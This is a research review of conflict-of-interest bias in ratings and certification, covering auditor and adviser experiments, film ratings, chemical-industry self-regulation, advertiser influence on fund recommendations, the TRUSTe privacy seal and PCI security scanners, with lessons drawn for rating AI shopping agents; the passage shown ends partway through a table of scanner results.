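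Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, and the two versions of each hypothetical case differed by only a sentence or so.

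These auditors also had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The evidence was weaker when the auditors made their own valuations. Those working for the company gave more favourable valuations, but Moore and colleagues report the difference as not significant (p = 0.081). The test statistic printed beside that figure would give a p-value of about 0.046, so one of the two must be wrong, though the result is borderline either way.

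The second experiment tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same description of the company. After advising their clients, the agents each gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, a figure from eight accounting and finance professors.

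Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. If the agents had been exaggerating only to please their clients, these private estimates should have agreed. The agents knew they might be biased but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million, which together explain about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

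The agents' pay made no significant difference. Some earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some might get future business from the client. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could have missed a fairly large effect of money. In a third experiment, everyone earned a flat fee, but some agents knew their clients better than others did. Private estimates again differed by role, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and how well the agents knew their clients had no significant effect. When the agents could bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

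One objection is that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had told their clients, and that a few dollars were not enough to make them reconsider. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility but reply that working professionals would feel more pressure to stay consistent. The low stakes are a more serious limitation, because no participant faced a lawsuit or a ruined career, either of which might make an auditor more careful.

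Conscious favouritism and sincere bias need different remedies. Backchecks and fines can deter someone who knowingly inflates a grade, because they will weigh the chance of being caught. Someone who believes in the grade sees nothing to hide and may ignore the threat, and telling them to be objective won't help either. The better remedy for sincere bias is to change how the grading is done, for example by hiding the maker's name from the person who scores the test, fixing the scoring rules before any results arrive, or giving doubtful cases to someone with no connection to the maker. Backchecks can still reveal sincere bias, because a retest doesn't depend on what the first rater believed, but they are much less useful if the retester has the same loyalties.

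### Disclosing the conflict

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to keep the tie and disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave readers worse off, although in theory readers who know about the tie will discount the rating. Cain gives the detailed results in a doctoral dissertation with the same main title.

In the first experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or clients. Clients estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. All clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client was accurate, while others earned more when the client's estimate was too high. Some clients of the advisers who gained from high estimates saw a notice,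 in large bold type under the advice, that explained how the adviser earned money.

Cain then ran a second version with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses and learned some of the real prices along the way.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
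| Coins: clients' average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: clients' pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: average advice (true average $190,384) | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: clients' average estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: clients' pay per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed the conflict. Clients became more sceptical, but not enough to offset this. With the houses, disclosure raised the average advice by about $19,300, while clients discounted it by only about $14,400 more. Clients' pay fell by more than a third. The loss in the coin experiment was smaller and just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). That experiment also had a flaw. People tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth, which explains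 why an undisclosed conflict barely hurt clients there.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty about slanting advice once they have warned the client, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Or they may inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it.

Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the person who suggested it wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that the number was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the type of warning made no significant difference. Shoppers may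 have the same difficulty ignoring an "A" rating that appears beside a note about funding.

Later work supports the finding about advisers more firmly than the one about clients. Sah (2019) repeated the main experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. But the replication found little or no sign that clients gave higher or less accurate estimates, or that they discounted the advice more.

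*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other experiments, in which disclosure helped. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure helped when advisers felt they should put the client first.

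Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, so any advice outside the range was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a bad adviser was certain to lose money if the client chose to impose a penalty. By contrast, they argue, a doctor with a financial tie can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim, that the treatment was right. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection is reasonable. It also suggests that disclosure might work for AI ratings when outsiders can rerun a test and show that a grade is wrong, because the rater would then find it harder to defend the grade as an honest difference of opinion.

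Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict. The three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. A review site that has to publish the fees it takes from makers may decide to refuse them, but an industry group can't stop being funded by its members without becoming a different kind of organization. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another experiment with coin jars, concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

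Some of the harm from disclosing a conflict of interest may not carry over to published ratings. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosure could reduce trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to help the adviser. Someone reading a grade on a website can ignore it without offending anybody. Cain also expects disclosure to help experienced buyers who know how far to discount advice, such as institutional investors. A large retailer choosing an AI agent for its customers might make good use of a note about who funds the ratings, even if most shoppers wouldn't.

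### From pollution readings to AI ratings

Like Gujarat's pollution auditors, laboratories that test shopping agents for their makers depend on repeat business and save money by testing less. If a plant that picks its own auditor tends to get a lenient one, an AI company that picks its own tester likely will too, at least until evidence from AI testing shows otherwise. But the inflation rate of 29 points shouldn't be applied to AI testers, because Gujarat's auditors were paid less than the job cost and the regulator barely read their reports.

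The trial also relied on powers that most AI raters don't have. The state could order a plant to accept an auditor it hadn't chosen, while the maker of an AI agent can usually refuse to be rated. The government had also already set the pollution limits. Randomly assigning testers would not fix a lenient pass mark that an industry group's members had set for themselves.

Backchecks are also harder to interpret for agents as erratic as those in Visa's trial. If two honest raters each tested an average agent from that trial on 15 tasks of similar difficulty, their pass rates would differ by at least 20 percentage points more than a third of the time by chance alone. Cutting a rater's pay over such a gap would often punish honest work. With 150 tasks each, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

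Repeating the test enough times on the same version of the agent solves that problem for facts such as what the agent bought, how much it paid, and whether an identical product was on sale for half the price. These facts are the nearest equivalent to a pollution reading, but other qualities have no such reference point. Raters may disagree about whether an agent should have asked before it accepted a substitute brand, or whether its description of a sponsored product was misleading. Paying raters for accuracy on such questions would mean paying them to agree with the second rater, even when that rater was biased. Moore and colleagues found that a client's interests could sway professional auditors precisely when the rules gave no clear answer, so a rater's ties may matter most for the qualities that are hardest to backcheck.

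## Statistical comparisons of ratings for members, paying customers and everyone else

Researchers who study other raters seldom have backchecks like those Duflo and colleagues used to measure false reporting in Gujarat. They usually have only the published ratings and a list of the rater's members or paying customers, so they check whether those companies' products are rated differently from products of similar quality made by others. The best-known comparisons of this kind cover Hollywood films, chemical plants and mutual funds. None covers AI products, so they don't show how large the effect would be for AI agents.

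### How the comparison works

When an industry group gives its members' AI agents better grades on average than other makers' agents, the cause may be favouritism, or the members may be bigger companies that make better agents. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs an independent measure of quality, such as their own test, to compare only agents that score the same on it. If the members' agents still get better grades, membership becomes a plausible explanation.

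This method's weakness is that the separate measure is never perfect. Suppose members' agents truly complete 70% of shopping tasks on average, other makers' agents complete 60%, and the group grades all of them honestly. The researcher tests each agent only a few times, so half of the variation in scores within each set of agents is luck. If a member's agent and an outsider's agent both score 65%, the member's was probably a little unlucky and the outsider's a little lucky. On average, their true rates would be about 67.5% and 62.5%. An honest rater would give the member's agent the better grade, and the researcher would mistake this for bias.

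In general, if d is the true difference in average quality and r is the share of the variation in the researcher's scores that reflects real quality, the false gap is

(1 − r) × d

Here it is 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. The same error can hide favouritism if the members' agents are worse than everyone else's. An honest rater would then give members lower ratings than non-members with the same scores, and a lenient rater might only raise members' ratings enough to match.

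Researchers have two main ways to reduce this problem. They can follow the same company before and after it joins or starts paying, which removes the effect of any differences between companies that stay constant over time. They can also look for a factor that affects whether a company has a tie but does not otherwise affect product quality. Both methods need particular kinds of data, and studies of the chemical industry show how much the results can depend on the method and data used.

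### Film ratings for studios and independents

In the United States, the Classification and Rating Administration gives films one of five ratings, from G (suitable for everyone) to NC-17 (adults only). Its *Classification and Rating Rules* describe it as an independent division of the Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade association, which set up the system with an association of cinema owners. A panel votes on each film's rating. The studios have pledged to submit all their films, while independent companies can release a film without a rating.

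Most disputes concern the line between PG-13 and R, because children under 17 need an adult with them to see an R-rated film. Children account for about a third of cinema receipts, so producers usually want the milder rating. But sex and violence also sell tickets, so a producer gains most from a racy or violent film rated PG-13.

Waguespack and Sorenson's *The Ratings Game* found that films distributed by the association's members received more lenient ratings than independent distributors' films with the same level of content. To control for content, they used data from Kids-in-Mind, a website that gives parents detailed information about what is in each film. In *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), a news release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Waguespack's university, Sorenson said that a film with a moderate amount of sex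 and violence might be twice as likely to get an R if it came from an independent distributor rather than a major studio, for example a 60% chance instead of 30%.

In one sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more at the box office than R-rated films. R-rated films also differ in subject, budget and audience, so the gap can't be attributed to the rating alone, but it suggests why a distributor would care about the rating.

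The researchers offered three explanations. A studio may have power over the board, a famous producer's reputation may colour the panel's view of a film, or the panel may typecast filmmakers. Directors with a history of R-rated films got stricter ratings for the same content, which is some support for typecasting. Films by well-connected producers and directors also got more lenient ratings, although those people are not members of the association. Some of the studios' advantage may therefore come from status, which could sway even a panel with no tie to them. A panel influenced by reputation might be sincere, like the auditors in the experiments of Moore and colleagues.

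A fourth explanation requires no bias. A studio that submits films every month learns where the line between PG-13 and R falls and can trim a scene just enough to get a PG-13, while a newcomer may leave the scene uncut. If the Kids-in-Mind scores are too coarse to reflect the cut, the two films will look alike to a researcher even though the panel saw a difference. On the other hand, an independent that expects a harsh rating can release its film unrated. Comparisons of ratings can't include such films, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

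The Motion Picture Association also surveys parents, because the film board wants its ratings to reflect their views. *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) covers what parents think of the rating system and which kinds of content concern them. Such a survey can't detect the gap that Waguespack and Sorenson found, since a parent who thinks a PG-13 was fair can't tell whether an independent film with the same scenes got an R.

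The film board was formally independent. After examining an industry programme with no outside checking, King and Lenox called the board "wholly independent" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and suggested it as an example of the checking such programmes need.

### Responsible Care, a badge for chemical companies

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

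Membership in Responsible Care worked more like a badge than a strict rating, because the program did not rank anyone. Its codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but let them set their own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of chemical executives, antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose, and it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

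King and Lenox asked whether members polluted less than other chemical companies and whether they improved faster. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories report their emissions, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

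Members were dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same business. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in the dirtier parts of the industry. Although this resembles adverse selection, King and Lenox found little sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. The association dated back to 1872 and gave the badge to companies that were already members. Anyone who took the badge as a sign of a cleaner company would still have been misled on average.

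The evidence on improvement is less clear. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members of Responsible Care reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. This second method can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left, and there were few of those. The sample included 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about saying that the programme made its members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other companies.

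The choice of comparison group mattered a great deal. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could point to real progress during the programme. But non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention towards the companies outside it.

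They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. If so, their slower progress might only mean they had fewer easy improvements left. The models also explained little of the year-to-year variation, because a factory's emissions tend to stay flat for years and then drop when it installs new equipment.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve the problem that companies choose whether to join, mainly by using the circumstances of a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a participant too. Only the membership has changed in Louisiana, so the programme is more likely to have caused any change in pollution there. The method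 fails if the plants share technology, because what Dow learned in New Jersey could also reduce pollution in Louisiana.

Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per worker, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at participants' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants. After allowing for differences between plants and for the choice to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction due to the programme, and in several of their analyses participants polluted 7–9% more than equivalent non-participants. These figures come from an early draft covering 2,735 plants. The published version, which covered 3,278 plants, found that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The estimated increase roughly doubled between the two versions, so it is not a precise measure of harm, but neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

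The two studies also disagree about data. King and Lenox used the annual change in production that plants report. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that many plants don't understand this figure, so a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. An AI rater that relies on makers' own usage or error statistics could have the same problem even if every maker is honest.

### What outside certification changed

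Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002), a student newspaper, that he was sceptical of industry self-regulation but thought some strategies could solve its problems. In 2005, Responsible Care adopted the obvious one and began requiring its members to get third-party certification. This allowed a second natural comparison, between participating plants and other chemical plants before and after the change.

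*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often participating facilities had accidents or how severe the accidents were. Accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest benefit.

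These results cast doubt on the view that an industry programme needs only an outside certifier to work well. One possible reason is that certifiers can confirm only what a standard requires. If the standard requires a company to have a procedure for reducing waste, a careful and honest certifier can approve a company whose waste is not falling. The auditors in Gujarat at least had to measure something with a legal limit. Like the waste certificate, a certificate for AI agents might show that a maker has a process for reviewing complaints but not whether its agents buy the right things.

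Outside certification may still matter as part of a larger system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and on clear, impartial checks of whether members comply. More successful programmes often use third parties for those checks. King has some stake in the reforms, as he mentions a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with helping to change Responsible Care.

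### The best case for industry-run programmes

Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses US reactors, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. Most importantly, the institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a plant so that the commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

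This fits the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, in which an industry body enforces its rules more strictly when officials may step in. But it is harder to test than Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time. That leaves nobody to compare the members with, so the effects of industry-wide programmes may be the hardest to measure. Rees's conclusion rests on a detailed case study, which can show how a programme worked but not what the reactors would have been like without it.

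Defenders of industry rating also like to cite video games. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which the games industry founded, labels games by age, and the US Federal Trade Commission has sent teenagers into shops to see whether they could buy games meant for adults. These tests show whether shops enforce the labels, but shops could perfectly enforce a label that was too lenient. To check the labels themselves, somebody independent would have to play a sample of games and rate them without knowing the board's decisions. Similarly, a retailer that refused to list any AI agent graded below B would give the grades more force without making them more accurate.

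### Magazines and their advertisers

The clearest comparison of paying and non-paying companies concerns mutual funds. In 1996 *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements from editors at several US personal finance publications who denied that advertisers influenced what they published. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) checked that claim in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, which covers three magazines (*Money*, *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*) and two newspapers (the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*) from January 1997 to December 2002.

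Of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in *Money* over the previous year, 83.8% had at least one fund on the magazine's yearly list of 100 recommended funds, compared with 7.2% of companies that had not advertised there. Much of this gap exists because big advertisers run more funds, so Reuter and Zitzewitz also compared individual funds. They found that 3.0% of the heavy advertisers' funds made the list, compared with 1.3% of the non-advertisers' funds.

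The advertisers may have had better funds. That possibility is easier to check for mutual funds than for films, because investors mostly want one measurable thing, a high return after fees for the risk taken. Reuter and Zitzewitz could control for most of what an editor might reasonably consider, such as past returns, fees, size, sales charges and the star rating from the research firm Morningstar, as well as each company's total advertising spending. They could then test whether a company that spent more in a particular magazine got better coverage there.

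Advertising raised a fund's chance of a recommendation in all three magazines. A further $1 million of advertising in *Money* raised each fund's chance by 0.2 percentage points, when the typical chance was about 0.5%. The same amount roughly doubled the typical chance in *SmartMoney* and slightly more than doubled it in *Kiplinger's*. If advertising had had no influence, an estimated eight or nine of the 100 places on *Money*'s list would have gone to other funds, as would about 23% of the favourable mentions in the other two magazines.

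The newspapers showed no such pattern. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero at the *Wall Street Journal* and not distinguishable from zero at the *New York Times*. The newspapers had less to lose by offending a fund advertiser. Mutual funds supplied 3.8% of advertising revenue at the *Journal* and 1.1% at the *Times*, compared with 15% at *Money*, 16% at *SmartMoney* and 28% at *Kiplinger's*. The comparison is imperfect because the *Journal* column in the study mostly reported fund news and seldom recommended funds.

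Reuter and Zitzewitz tested whether readers' liking for certain fund companies could explain both the advertising and the coverage. If so, a magazine should also criticise those companies' funds more often, since readers would want bad news as well. The researchers found no increase in unfavourable mentions. They also found that companies that had just begun to advertise did better in *Money* and *SmartMoney* than companies that had not. The evidence on companies that stopped advertising in *Kiplinger's* was weak. Nobody assigned the advertising at random, so another explanation remains possible, but it would have to fit all of these results.

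The cost to readers was small, because the funds that owed their place to advertising later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. Neither group did better than average, and readers of *Kiplinger's* or *SmartMoney* would have done better if the magazines had picked the funds with the lowest fees. Even so, a favourable mention in a personal finance magazine was followed by inflows equal to 7–8% of a fund's assets over the next year, so the mention was valuable to the fund company.

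A rater without a funding tie can still be a poor judge of a product. *Consumer Reports* takes no advertising, but the US share funds it recommended did slightly worse than similar funds, by 0.13 percentage points a month. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for risk.

Favouring advertisers may harm readers more with AI agents than it did with funds. Editors could favour advertisers with little harm to readers because there were thousands of funds and it was hard to predict which would do best. Agents seem to differ more, as the gap between expensive and cheap models in Visa's trial suggests, so replacing one of the best agents with an advertiser's mediocre one could do real harm.

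Reuter had earlier found a similar bias in wine ratings, as he and Zitzewitz summarise. He compared scores in *Wine Spectator*, which accepts advertising, with scores for the same wines in *Wine Advocate*, which doesn't. Advertisers got slightly higher scores in *Wine Spectator*, although the magazine says it tastes wines blind. About half of the difference came from the magazine retasting advertisers' wines, and the rest could reflect the two magazines' tastes. Selective retests raise scores even when each tasting is blind and fair, so hiding makers' names from an industry group's testers would not be enough to prevent bias.

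The *Journal* took far more money from mutual funds than any of the magazines did, about $48.5 million a year against *Kiplinger's* $12.2 million, but showed no bias. Bias seems to have depended on how much a publication relied on that money, so the most useful disclosure for any review site that earns money from the companies it reviews may be the share of its income that comes from them.

### Trying the method on AI agents

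Comparing the grades of members' and non-members' agents requires a good separate measure of quality, which a short test would not provide. If the true pass rates of different agents vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the average agent passes 57% of tasks, as in Visa's trial, only about 38% of the variation in scores on a 15-task test would reflect real quality. If members' agents were 10 points better, an honest rater would appear to favour them by about 6 points after adjusting for test scores. With 150 tasks, this apparent bias would shrink to about 1.4 points.

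The small number of makers is a harder limit. Reuter and Zitzewitz studied thousands of funds, and King and Lenox studied thousands of factories. Perhaps 20 companies make shopping agents worth grading. If ten belonged to the industry group and the unexplained variation in grades had a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 9 points between members and the rest. Testing several versions of each agent wouldn't help much, because versions from the same maker tend to share strengths and faults.

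In such a small market, a researcher could learn more by tracking how a maker's grade changes when its ties to the rater change. When a maker joins the group, starts to advertise on a review site or sells itself to the owner of a rater, the date is known and its agent often stays the same. If the grade rises but a retest of the agent gives the same result as before, quality can't explain the rise. This only works if someone has kept the old version of the agent, or at least a record of how it performed.

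### The studies side by side

| Study | Tie | Comparison | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waguespack and Sorenson | Studio's membership of the film rater's parent association | Members' and independents' films with similar content | Members get milder ratings; an independent's moderate film may be twice as likely to get an R | Coarse content scores; studios may be better at editing to the line |
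| King and Lenox | Membership of the chemical association | Members' and non-members' emissions, 1987–1996 | Members dirtier and slower to improve | Improvement gap not significant when companies are compared only with themselves |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Same | Participating and equivalent plants, 1988–2001 | No benefit; pollution up to 7–9% higher in the draft and 15.9% higher in the published version | Estimates vary with data and method |
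| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | Membership, with outside certification from 2005 | 821 plants before and after the change | No discernible average effect on emissions | An average can hide gains at some plants |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Accidents at 1,136 facilities before and after the change | No significant effect | Accidents are rare, so a small benefit is hard to detect |
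| Reuter and Zitzewitz, magazines | Advertising | Advertisers' and other companies' funds with similar records | About 8–9% of places on one list and 23% of favourable mentions elsewhere due to advertising | Nobody assigned the advertising at random |
| Reuter and Zitzewitz, newspapers | Advertising, but a small share of revenue | Same | None found | One column reported news more than it recommended funds |
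| Reuter's wine study | Advertising | Scores for the same wines in a magazine without advertising | Slightly higher scores for advertisers, about half through retasting | The two magazines may have different tastes |

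## Independent retests of certified websites, payment systems and apps

The film and fund studies had to infer what an honest rating would have been. Other researchers measure a certificate's accuracy directly. Some retest certified products, while others build a product with known faults, submit it for certification and count the faults the certifier misses.

These methods reveal much less about why a certificate is wrong. A certifier may miss a fault because its standard is out of date or doesn't cover it, or because its testers lack skill. It may also find the fault and pass the product anyway. Only that last case points towards a conflict of interest, so the most useful retests record what the certifier saw as well as what it approved. The best examples concern websites, payment systems and phone apps, which aren't AI agents but, like them, are software that changes often and handles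 people's money or personal data.

### A privacy seal that marked worse websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay a yearly fee to display a privacy seal, and the best-known seal came from the company TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave every sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

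| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were trustworthy, but a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Sites with the seal of the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a US network of local business associations, were better than average. But there were only 287 of them, and chance alone would produce a result that good about 7% of the time.

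Adverse selection can explain how a seal ends up on worse sites. Suppose there are 10,000 websites, of which 250 are bad. Good sites gain little from a seal, so 4% of them apply. Bad sites have more need to reassure visitors, so 20% apply. The certifier approves all 390 good applicants and rejects some of the 50 bad ones.

| Bad applicants turned away | Sites with the seal | Bad sites among them | Rate |
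|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 50 | 11.4% |
| Half | 415 | 25 | 6.0% |
| 80% | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 395 | 5 | 1.3% |

A certifier that catches half of the bad applicants may sound useful, but its seal marks sites more than twice as bad as average. If a is the share of good sites that apply and b the share of bad ones, the seal is a good sign only when the certifier turns away more than

1 − a/b

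of the bad applicants. Here that is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Edelman states the same condition differently: a seal is informative only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones do. In the TRUSTe data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held the seal and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did.

Careless checking alone can't explain that result. If good and bad sites had applied equally often and TRUSTe had approved them all, the seal would have been worthless but not a bad sign. Worse sites must also have been more likely to apply.

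TRUSTe's sites still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, although the gap shrank to very roughly 7% against 5%. Edelman restricted the comparison because such sites may be more likely to want a privacy seal, and they have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of plain text does. Edelman writes that the BBB result also held up in this group, but the printed estimate has a minus sign, which would mean that the BBB's sites were worse. The estimate is not statistically significant with either sign.

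TRUSTe's checks were light, relying mainly on sites' own assessments and users' complaints. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had withdrawn two certificates in ten years.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman blames the way certifiers earn money, since they collect a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. But the BBB also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, so a funding tie alone was not enough to make a seal bad. The BBB required applicants to belong to a local chapter and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it was slow to approve them. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its reliability seal had some 50,000 members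 and lighter checks, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy.

Edelman also checked TRUSTe's old member lists. SiteAdvisor rated 2.2% of the January 1999 members untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the January 2006 members. Both rates are lower than the 5.4% above, apparently because the lists include members outside the popular sites. Edelman attributes the increase to reputable founding members giving the seal a good name, which later attracted worse sites while consumers were slow to notice. The evidence for this is weaker than the main comparison because it applies recent ratings to old lists. Dishonest members that closed before SiteAdvisor could test them would make the early years look cleaner than they were.

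TRUSTe replied that the study contained inaccuracies and did not explain its assumptions, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said two of the four untrustworthy members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme and a third was on its customer list because of a database error. The objection about privacy is fair, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But Edelman cites an earlier study by LaRose and Rifon that examined privacy. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

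### The yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it checked every year that its members still met its criteria, including by looking for material changes to their privacy policies, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* (2014). In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If its membership had stayed at about 1,554, the January 2006 figure, TRUSTe would have had to do nearly 11,000 checks over those seven years, and the alleged failures would be about one in eleven.

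The FTC also objected that TRUSTe let websites go on calling it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008 (Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*). Visitors would have underestimated TRUSTe's interest in keeping those sites as customers.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000, The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014) reported. That is less than $200 for each skipped check, while a seal could cost a member thousands of dollars a year. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. It forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said in response that the company took its role very seriously, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

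Nearly all of the missed checks came after the data in Edelman's study, so the case does not confirm the study's figures. It does establish that certifications can be unreliable because the certifier skipped checks, rather than because it misjudged what it checked. Retests alone can only suggest that cause.

### A test shop with 35 planted flaws

Online shops that take card payments must meet a security standard from the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, which Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up. Most small shops show that they comply with a questionnaire they fill in themselves and a remote scan every quarter. Under this vendor-pays model, the shop chooses and pays a scanning company that the Council has approved after a test.

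Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working online shop with 35 planted security flaws, 29 of which could be found from outside. The standard required shops to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers ordered scans as ordinary customers, fixed only what each scanner required, and rescanned until the shop passed. Four of the six scanners were on the Council's approved list.

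| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Found, not enforced, though the standard requires a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 1 |
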